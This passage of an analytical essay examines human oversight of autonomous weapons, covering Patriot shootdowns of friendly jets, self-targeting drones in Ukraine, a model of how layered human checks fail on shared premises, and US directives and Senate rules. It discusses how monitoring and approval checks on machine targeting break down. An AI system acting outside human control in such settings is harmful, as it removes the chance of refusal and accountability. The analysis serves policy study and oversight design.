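Reporters also lost the distinction between ordering a battery to launch status and ordering it to fire. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* quotes Central Command's summary, in which the command centre ordered the battery "to launch status" and the launch followed. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) paraphrases this as an order to launch two missiles. Central Command also said that soldiers had violated the procedures for obtaining launch status, but did not explain how.

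The accounts disagree about what the radars had detected. According to Central Command, two batteries and the command centre all mistook the jet for a missile, and became more confident as their reports matched. Hawley writes that radar interference had created a false track, and that the interceptor found no missile there and used its own seeker to lock on to the jet instead. Either way, the matching reports were weaker evidence than they seemed, because batteries with similar radars and software can make the same error.

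The Defense Science Board found that Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and judged that eight of the engagements succeeded and the ninth probably did. Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, so the two mistaken shootdowns amount to about one per 20,000 sorties. Hawley instead counts them as two out of 11 engagements. A crew that has just received a warning needs something like Hawley's figure, because it already knows that the software has reported a missile.

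Closer human control would not have ruled out such errors. In December 2024 the American cruiser *Gettysburg* fired at two US Navy jets and hit one. Investigators blamed miscommunication and oversights that followed a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment, according to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

### Autonomous drones in Ukraine

With most of the AI-guided drones in Ukraine, a pilot finds and designates the target, and software steers the drone through the end of the attack even if jamming cuts the radio link. The onboard computer of one Ukrainian model takes control for the last 500 metres, according to NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026). With such a drone, a person has at least looked at the target and judged whether it met the conditions for lethal force. There is public evidence of two attacks in which no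 person did this.

The earlier one took place in 2024 near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut, and became public in June 2026. Ukrainian forces reportedly sent ten quadcopters to the front in what their developer, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, called "Terminator mode", in which onboard software searched for targets and attacked them with no link to an operator. Piloted drones later inspected the area, and reviewers counted "a couple of soldiers, one truck", according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026).

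Nearly all of this comes from Kokhanovskyy, who makes and sells drones. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that Kyiv has not confirmed his account and officially fields no fully autonomous weapons. His claim is plausible because the technology existed by then and he had no obvious reason to invent a test that contradicts his government's position. But no outside party has checked the number of deaths.

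AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* quotes him as saying of the drone, "Everything it sees will be killed". If that was literally true, the only real condition for attack was being in the chosen area, with no exception for a medic or for a soldier trying to surrender. That condition resembles Medina's definition of the enemy at My Lai as everyone who remained.

The second attack is better documented. On 6 July 2026, about six small Russian drones flew towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, 14 kilometres from the front. One struck the wall of an apartment building and killed three civilians: Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men aged 41 and 48. According to Ukrainian officers and drone experts cited in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026), the drone's operators had programmed it to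 fly to the station, and its software then selected the exact target, most likely propane tanks.

The drones transmitted no radio signals and had cameras but no antennas. Investigators found a cheap Nvidia computer in the wreckage. Its contents were unencrypted, so they could see the terrain images it used for navigation and the code that specified which kinds of object to attack. Nvidia confirmed the model from the newspaper's photographs. But those photographs showed two other drones that had failed to explode, and Meduza (2026) points out that the article did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. It is therefore well established that Russia was flying self-targeting drones at the city, but the account of this particular drone depends more on Ukrainian officials.

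The drone seems to have hit the building because of a navigation failure on its way to the petrol station, so the three deaths may have had little to do with target recognition. If it had worked perfectly, it would have blown up propane tanks at a petrol station in a city, because people had chosen that target. Local air defence officials describe such tanks and pumps as civilian objects. Several of Calley's soldiers refused to shoot the villagers at My Lai, and Arkhipov withheld his consent to firing the nuclear torpedo. A machine that applies its settings exactly also removes the chance of such a refusal.

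These were probably not the first autonomous attacks. According to Newshub's *Drones that kill without human input already used in conflicts* (2021), a UN panel reported that year that drones in Libya had been programmed to attack without a data link, though it was unclear whether they killed anyone. An analyst cited in UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* (2026) said that by December 2026 Russia was using AI-equipped drones against Zaporizhzhia and Kyiv, and that their target recognition still made many errors.

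### How does a permission end without a link?

A commander can call back a patrol by radio. But once the drones had been launched at the target area near Chasiv Yar, nobody could have stopped them or known if a villager had walked into the area. Perimeter, by contrast, passed authority to a human crew in a bunker when it lost contact with the Soviet General Staff.

Designers often leave out the radio link because an enemy can jam the signal or use it to find the pilot. Kramer reports that drone pilots have become prime targets. Even a channel used only for recall would give the enemy something to jam or imitate.

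If a weapon has no communications link, its operators must decide before launch when its permission to attack expires. A time limit, a map boundary or an empty battery can end the search, but not in response to news. If a drone may search for 30 minutes and a ceasefire begins five minutes after launch, it can go on attacking for 25 minutes after its permission has ended. A shorter limit reduces the danger but leaves less time to find a target. The problem is far worse for a weapon that waits beside a road for a week.

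Someone must also decide what a drone does when time runs out. Ellsberg's pilots at Kunsan were supposed to fly home if no order came. A drone could do the same, land, or destroy itself in the air, possibly with people below. Some of the Russian drones in Zaporizhzhia failed to detonate and stayed largely intact, so a weapon can remain dangerous after its mission ends.

Small Wars Journal warns that autonomous weapons may leave no operator logs or video, which makes unlawful attacks harder to prove. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) adds that once the link to the operator is gone, legal responsibility depends only on what people entered before launch. In Zaporizhzhia, it says, the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". Investigators there could read the settings from the wreckage, which is better evidence of what the weapon was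 supposed to attack than most witnesses can give about a spoken order. They could do so only because the computer survived and nobody had encrypted it. A unit could preserve this evidence by filing a signed copy of the settings before each launch.

This would work only if the settings stayed the same. Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* warns that weapons that keep learning after deployment may stop behaving as they did when officials certified them. Such a weapon could drift from its orders much as the interception crews in Peru did. Neither the Ukrainian nor the Russian incident is known to have involved a weapon of this kind.

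### Can weapons control status govern such weapons?

Will Thibeau, a policy analyst at the Claremont Institute, argues in The Blaze (2026) that the armed forces already have the rules they need for autonomous weapons. A commander would set a weapon to "hold", "tight" or "free", as commanders do for air defence crews, depending on how hard it is to tell targets from everyone else. In a war in the Taiwan Strait, with little civilian shipping, "tight" or even "free" could be defensible. In central Tehran, the weapon would be on "hold", and a person would have to authorise each attack. Troops already know these terms, and a named commander would answer for each status.

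In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) opposes letting machines decide whether to use lethal force in ground combat. He led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009, when his snipers and machine-gunners both reported enemy movement and radio intercepts seemed to confirm it. He authorised them to fire, they hit the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded. He thinks software that flagged contradictions might have helped him. But he argues that judging whether a child at a roadside is playing or planting a bomb requires an understanding of people that more data will not supply.

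Ramos and Thibeau agree on more than their conclusions suggest. Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, and Thibeau would keep a person in charge of each shot in a city. They disagree mainly about whether a commander should be able to relax that rule, and whether better technology could ever justify doing so.

The Patriot cases are a problem for both, since they happened in the sky, the supposedly easy environment. They also expose a gap in the statuses. The Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft in 2003, so its position towards them was close to "weapons hold". But "hold" still permits self-defence, which was the battery's justification for shooting down the Tornado. After a Patriot shot down the F/A-18, the Air Force took away the units' authority to fire even in self-defence and required its own approval for every shot. Hawley thinks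 this effectively took them out of the fight, because ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for the units to get approval.

The terms "hold", "tight" and "free" also need to be defined for each machine. A Patriot crew taught to trust the software could accept its classification as the positive identification that "tight" requires. Two drones set to "tight" could use quite different identification thresholds. Under "free", a friendly plane with a broken transponder may become a permitted target. A commander cannot switch a drone from "free" to "hold" after launch if the drone has no communications link.

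Thibeau's proposal is still worth adopting because it would record who chose how much freedom a weapon would have. It would need a published table of what each status means for each weapon, covering self-defence and the loss of contact. Without that table, the commander would be responsible for choosing a status whose meaning an engineer had decided.

### Other systems that act on thresholds

The same problems arise wherever equipment acts on preset limits. Hawley applies the lessons from the Patriot to aircraft autopilots and self-driving cars, whose operators get little practice and are slow to take over when something unusual happens.

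Designers also have to decide how the system should treat a missing signal. A chemical plant can shut down when a pressure sensor fails, which costs money but is usually safe. Air defence has no equally safe choice, because treating a missing signal as hostile killed the Tornado's crew, and treating it as friendly could let a missile through.

If a system acts as soon as all its conditions hold, whoever meets the last one makes the decision to act, knowingly or not. Suppose a conveyor belt runs whenever its power is on and its guard is closed. If the guard is already closed, a technician who resets the circuit breaker after a repair starts the belt, even if they meant only to restore power. Engineers can prevent this by requiring a separate start command after every reset. Over Karbala, the equivalent would have been a separate order to fire once the launchers were ready. The Patriot's semi-automatic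 mode already required such an order.

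## Do several layers of human approval keep an autonomous weapon within its orders?

An autonomous weapon attacks without anyone approving the specific target, but people approve the weapon and its use at several earlier stages. A government permits that type of weapon, officials approve the design, a commander orders the mission and an operator switches the weapon on. Some systems also require a person to confirm each target, but a weapon that always waits for this confirmation is not autonomous. Approvers can stop only the mistakes they can see at their own stage.

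| Stage | Who approves | What they can know | What they usually cannot know |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Policy | Political leaders and their lawyers | The type of weapon, the law, the general risks | Anything about a particular mission |
| Design review | Senior officials, advised by testers | How the weapon performed in tests | Where units will use it and how enemies will adapt |
| Mission order | The commander | The area, the hours, recent intelligence | Who will be there when the weapon arrives |
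| Activation | The operator | The settings and the latest news from the area | Which target the weapon will hit, when and where |
| Single engagement | A reviewer with a live picture | What the target looks like now | Whether the intelligence behind the label is right |

Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that even the operator may not know what an autonomous weapon will strike, because it attacks whatever matches its target profile.

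Suppose an army sends a drone to search ten kilometres of road and attack armoured vehicles. In tests, the drone mistook one tractor in 200 for an armoured vehicle. The reviewers accepted this error rate because the army planned to use the drone only where farmers had fled. The commander chose the road because a report described the villages along it as empty, and the operator checked the settings and launched. That morning, families are driving home along the road with 40 tractors, so the drone has about an 18 percent chance of attacking at least one of them.

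The reviewers, the commander and the operator all did their jobs, but all relied on the belief that the villages were empty. Lieutenant Colonel Barker similarly predicted that the civilians of My Lai would have left for market. Someone watching live video could have seen the families, but nobody watches it when the weapon is autonomous.

### How much does another check help?

Suppose a wrong target has entered the process and *k* people check it independently. If each misses the error with probability *q*, all of them miss it with probability *q*ᵏ. With three checkers who each miss one error in ten, the probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 percent.

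If a share *c* of errors rests on a premise that every checker accepts, nobody catches those errors. The remaining share, 1 − *c*, gets through with probability *q*ᵏ as before, so the total share missed is *c* + (1 − *c*) × *q*ᵏ. If *c* is 5 percent, three checkers miss 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001, or about 5.1 percent of errors, which is about 50 times as many as when the checks are fully independent.

| Checkers, each missing 10% of ordinary errors | *c* = 0 | *c* = 1% | *c* = 5% | *c* = 20% |
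| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 10.9% | 14.5% | 28% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.0% | 6.0% | 20.8% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 5.1% | 20.1% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 1.0% | 5.0% | 20.0% |

A second checker is well worth having in every column. After that, the total is close to *c*, and extra checkers cannot push it below *c*. If an army with three checkers and a *c* of 5 percent added ten more, it would lower the total by about a tenth of a percentage point. If it instead reduced *c* to 1 percent, for example by giving one checker a separate source of information, it would lower the total by four points.

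Even these figures may be too optimistic. The formula assumes that every checker could see the error, but a minister who approved the drone two years ago had no chance of noticing the tractors, so five approvals can include fewer than five checks. People may also take less care when they know that others will check after them. Three checkers who each miss 46 percent of errors are together no better than one who misses 10 percent. Adding checkers also increases the number of proper targets refused. If each checker wrongly refuses 5 percent, three of them refuse about 14 percent.

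Several inquiries suggest that *c* is not small. In Uruzgan, the drone crew and the air controller both expected insurgents. Admiral Less approved the *Vincennes*'s attack based on information from the ship itself, which was asking to fire. Planners of the strike on the school at Minab used a database entry that earlier reviews had not corrected. In Peru, the general and his command post depended on the same relay officer, and Patriot batteries with similar radars confirmed one another's false missile detections. Matching reports also misled Ramos, who had by then been in a firefight in Afghanistan for about twenty hours.

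We cannot estimate *c* from these cases, though, because people investigate the errors that got through. Even if *c* were only 1 percent, about 91 percent of the errors that got past three checkers would rest on a shared premise. We should therefore expect to find a shared premise behind most disasters, whether such errors are rare or common.

Peru provides better evidence because investigators examined every shootdown. Visual signals were missing in all 15, yet officers had reported violations in only one. For that omission, *c* was close to 100 percent. It was probably much lower for errors that people in the programme had no reason to overlook, so a single value of *c* for a whole system would not mean much. *c* will tend to be highest where all the checkers use the same text, sensor or informant.

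### What the American rules require

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in November 2012. According to FAS, it was meant to reduce failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", from causes such as human error, bad software, lost communications and cyber attacks. That aim fits the tractors, which nobody meant to hit. It fits the Minab school less well, because the weapons worked there but the strike rested on a false belief about the building.

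The Pentagon revised the directive in January 2023 but left its core unchanged, according to ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023). It still required extensive testing, reviews and management oversight before approval. Breaking Defense reported that the text grew from 15 pages to 24 and gained a flowchart of go/no-go decisions, but set no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons. A new working group would help with the senior-level reviews, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023).

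The directive's central standard requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", as quoted in AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). "Appropriate" has no clear definition, and the phrase does not require anyone to approve each attack. A reviewer could think judgement at the mission stage is enough, while a commander assumes the reviewer has made the weapon safe for any mission. People who disagree about its meaning can all accept the wording, as with "presence" in Beirut.

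On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it annually after that (White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026)). CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that this puts the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. Yearly review could help keep the approvals from becoming outdated, but officers in Peru rewrote their procedure about once a year and lost a safeguard that way. A week after the order, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth to ask how he would limit the risks if a quick rewrite shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement. The 90 days ended on 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text is the best available guide to the rules.

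People also dispute what the directive should cover. CSIS wants to treat the whole chain of software, from finding a target to hitting it, as a weapon system. That would bring design reviewers closer to errors like the one at Minab, which began long before anyone launched a missile. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favours a more modest update of the existing definitions.

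Other guidance is already moving away from human approval of each engagement. The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026, and it now envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" instead of systems in which a person starts the action, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine also warns that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official said in response that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

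Monitoring is a weaker check than approval, just as the Patriot's automatic mode gave operators less control than its semi-automatic mode. If an officer fails to look at one proposed attack in five, an approval system delays the unseen attacks, while a monitoring system carries them out, including any mistakes.

### Does anyone carry out the design reviews?

A required review can catch problems only if someone has the time and skill to do it. In October 2026 the GAO, Congress's audit agency, published a survey of officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that six had identified risks in using their systems in the field. Four said their requirements did not match the department's six principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor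 the system continuously after deployment.

Ten projects are too few to represent the rest. Some were at an early stage, most teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the principles, and not all the systems were weapons. The principles come from a memo and are not binding in the way Directive 3000.09 is. The staffing shortage and delays are harder to discount. The division that teaches the department these principles had filled three of its ten posts. A council meant to coordinate the work did not meet from the end of 2024 until August 2025, and 29 of 64 planned actions were still incomplete in April 2026, according to UA.News' *GAO*. The Pentagon agreed that it should deal with the vacancies, but its officials did not expect to fill them during a reorganisation.

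Uncertainty about monitoring matters because a weapon can pass its tests and then meet conditions the testers did not anticipate. *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* (Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro, 2026) proposes remedies that include limits on a weapon's design and oversight throughout its life.

For a time, Anthropic tried to act as another check at the policy stage. The check was independent because the company, a supplier, did not answer to the people whose plans it was questioning. Anthropic wanted a contractual assurance that the military would not use its Claude models in fully autonomous weapons, but Hegseth insisted on any use that the Pentagon considered lawful. When the company refused to drop its terms, the department labelled it a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued. The Pentagon still uses models from Google, OpenAI and xAI, according to Hindustan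 Times' *U.S. Was Unprepared for Drone Warfare, Pentagon’s Emil Michael Says*, so one supplier's refusal could not keep such models out of weapons.

### The Senate's proposal

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a more exact set of rules as part of the annual defence bill. It kept the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but tried to give it content. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, lists the main requirements:

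- Operators can supervise the weapon, intervene, end its operation and take manual control.
- Controllers receive enough data to monitor it.
- The system keeps records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets.
- It operates within the law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement.
- Testers try it in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts.
- The Pentagon collects reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

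The text would also write the directive's review process into law and forbid the use of AI in any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The ban would rule out a Perimeter system without a human crew, though it would not stop AI from choosing nuclear targets. Even with these limits, the committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons.

The requirement to operate within the rules of engagement is the hardest to meet. An engineer can build a switch that ends an attack, but nobody has a setting for "hostile intent", as with the gun at the gate. Testing would also be difficult, because the Pentagon's budget request would cut funding for its operational test office by two-thirds.

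The bill then stalled over other issues. On 14 July the Senate voted 50 to 46 to begin debate, short of the number its rules require. Democrats cited the war with Iran and the size of the budget (MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*). A week later the House narrowly passed its own version and arranged to attach a disputed measure on voter identification (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). The House committee's draft would require the Pentagon to update its directive with many of the same issues in mind, but would leave it much more freedom. The Senate's provisions had apparently not become law by early December 2026.

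### One command to build the weapons

On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced the US Autonomous Warfare Command, a four-star headquarters for autonomous weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo of 30 November requires the Pentagon to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and the command to begin operating by 1 October. The command's approved mission is to build large numbers of cheap unmanned weapons quickly and to win "the cost exchange", which means destroying things that cost the enemy more than the weapons cost the United States.

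The president can create the command without a new law, but he must notify Congress within 60 days and the Senate must confirm the commander. The special powers over budgets and purchasing that Hegseth wants may need legislation, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The Senate committee's bill includes a similar command, but Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reported in December that support for including it in the final bill was doubtful. If the final bill leaves it out, Hegseth could still delegate powers he already has under the memo's plan.

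A single command could make approvals more consistent by giving every operator the same training and publishing one table of what "hold", "tight" and "free" mean for each weapon. But it could also make the layers of approval less independent. The Senate version would give the new command authority over operational testing, so officers under pressure to field weapons quickly would also judge whether those weapons were ready. The officers who reviewed Peru's videotapes had a similar conflict of interest. An outside tester would be a better second check, provided it had the money to do the work.

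### What the talks in Geneva decided

No treaty requires any of these approvals. The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons limits arms such as mines and blinding lasers, and its 128 member states have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years. At their review conference, which ended on 21 November 2026, they decided to spend two more years working out an "instrument". A group of government experts will draft it and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

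Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed negotiating a binding treaty, and about 100 supported binding rules (Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*). The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal, and any one of them could have blocked it because the convention works by consensus. Russia's procedural objections had already forced the cancellation of several meetings that week (The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'*, 2026).

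The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. It wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. Such a ban would apply at the policy stage and would not depend on anyone noticing a mistake later. It would have covered the drones reportedly sent to hunt soldiers near Chasiv Yar, but perhaps not the one apparently looking for propane tanks in Zaporizhzhia.

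The general law of war, including the duties to distinguish civilians from fighters and to take precautions, already applies to all these weapons. Governments have not agreed on who must check that a weapon can be used in line with those duties, or when the check must happen.

### Which past failures would these rules have caught?

The comparison below covers which approver had the best chance of stopping each recorded failure, and whether the 2023 directive or the Senate text would have helped. It is partly hypothetical, because most of the failures involved ordinary weapons or happened before the directive existed.

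| Failure | Best stage for catching it | Would the rules have helped? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patriot and the Tornado, 2003 | Design review | Probably, if testers had included friendly aircraft that did not answer identification signals |
| Patriot and the F/A-18, 2003 | Activation | Perhaps, if the required monitoring data had shown the director which mode the batteries were in |
| *Vincennes*, 1988 | Single engagement | Partly, since the ship's systems had the right altitude but its captain did not |
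| Uruzgan, 2010 | Single engagement | Unlikely, since people had already watched live video for hours |
| School at Minab, 2026 | Mission order | Unlikely, since the rules concern the weapon more than the target list |
| Missing signals in Peru, 1995–2001 | Policy | Perhaps, if officers had reported near misses honestly |
| Drones near Chasiv Yar, 2024 | Design review | Yes under a law like the Senate's, since nobody could intervene after launch |

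The rules would help most with equipment faults and least with false beliefs. Even the entry for the Tornado may overstate their effect, because the Army went to war although the identification system had performed poorly in exercises. A review helps only if the reviewers can delay or reject a weapon their commanders want.

The *Vincennes* case also shows that adding human approval does not always help. Another officer who heard the same false reports that the aircraft was descending would probably have believed them. But an alarm that compared the spoken reports with the recorded altitude might have made Captain Rogers stop.

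The Senate's requirements would be hard to meet for drones without a radio link, because an operator cannot supervise them or take manual control. A timer might count as a way of ending a drone's operation, but not as a way of intervening in it. An army that wants weapons to work through jamming would have to seek an exemption or argue for a very loose reading of "supervise".

None of the rules discussed here would clearly have saved the children at Minab. That would have required a rule at the mission stage, such as one that nobody may approve a building as a target until an analyst has compared its record with a recent image. Such a rule is easy to state and to check, and it would have tested the shared premise directly, which another signature on the same target list would not.

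### What happens when targets outnumber reviewers?

An opinion article in The Cipher Brief about the war in Ukraine argues that even a well-designed approval can become a formality when there are more targets than anyone can examine. Ukraine's Avengers software analyses video from drones and cameras and can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week. People still validate the targets and decide which are worth using a weapon on. But the article warns that exhausted analysts may "rubber-stamp" suggestions they have no time to evaluate, and says this has already happened in Gaza.

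Twelve thousand targets a week is one every 50 seconds, day and night, which is too many for one person to check but not for an army. If a proper check takes five minutes, 12,000 checks take 1,000 hours, or the working week of 25 people. Two independent checks of each target would take 50 people. That is not many for a country that builds millions of drones, so the number of targets does not by itself make review impossible.

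Timing is a more serious obstacle. Targets appear in bursts, and a vehicle may drive off before anyone has finished checking it. Experienced operators are also scarce. The Cipher Brief reports that one Ukrainian brigade lost up to 70 percent of its drone operators in a single week, which is a strong reason to do without them where possible. Robin Geiss, the head of the UN's disarmament research institute, warned more broadly that AI was "crowding out" human decisions as forces attack more targets each day, according to *AI on track to ‘crowd out’ human decision-making in warfare*, a UN News item reposted by kolaking.

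The formula implies that three hurried reviewers can let through more errors than one careful reviewer, even though they look like the stronger safeguard on an organisation chart. Suppose 2 percent of the 12,000 identifications are wrong, which is 240 a week. A careful reviewer who catches 90 percent of them lets 24 through. A hurried reviewer who catches only 10 percent lets 216 through, and three in a row still let through about 175, even if they work independently.

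Some decisions leave no time for review. Ukraine's Octopus drone intercepts incoming Russian drones without a person approving each interception, and waiting for approval in a mass attack could lead to deaths on the ground. The Cipher Brief proposes requiring approval of each engagement only for slow, high-stakes decisions, and letting supervised weapons handle fast defence within preset rules. This division is sensible where the target is an unmanned drone and no other aircraft are nearby, but the Patriot crews were also engaged in fast defence and shared the sky with manned aircraft.

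A flawed reviewer still prevents some errors, which is a good reply to the claim that approval has become a fiction. In Colombia's restarted programme against drug flights, safety monitors objected in ten missions. The helicopter crew in Uruzgan stopped firing when they saw brightly coloured clothes. They stopped too late for many of the passengers, but the clothes would not have stopped a machine set to detect vehicles. Even the reviewer in the example who catches only one error in ten stops 24 mistaken identifications a week.

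The two positions are more compatible than they first seem. The Cipher Brief argues against relying on an operator's final click under fire, but it does not propose abolishing review. It argues that governments should decide in advance which decisions people must make and how much work each person can handle. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, calls more simply for "appropriate human judgment at every level", which doesn't specify how long anyone should spend on a review. He added that American targeting still depends less on AI than on intelligence reports, satellite images and other human work, but planning for the strike that hit the school had involved an AI targeting system.

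An army could test whether its reviewers are still checking suggestions by slipping known errors into a training queue, such as a school with an old military label or a truck full of farm workers, and counting how many each reviewer catches. Approval rates are not enough, because if 98 percent of suggestions are right, a person who approves everything is right 98 percent of the time. The same test would show whether the layers are independent. Suppose a shared cause makes all three reviewers miss 5 percent of errors (*c*), and each reviewer separately misses 10 percent of the rest (*q*). Each would then miss about 145 of 1,000 planted errors. If their mistakes were independent, all three would miss the same error only about three times. With the shared cause, they would do so about 51 times, and those cases would show which premises nobody was checking.
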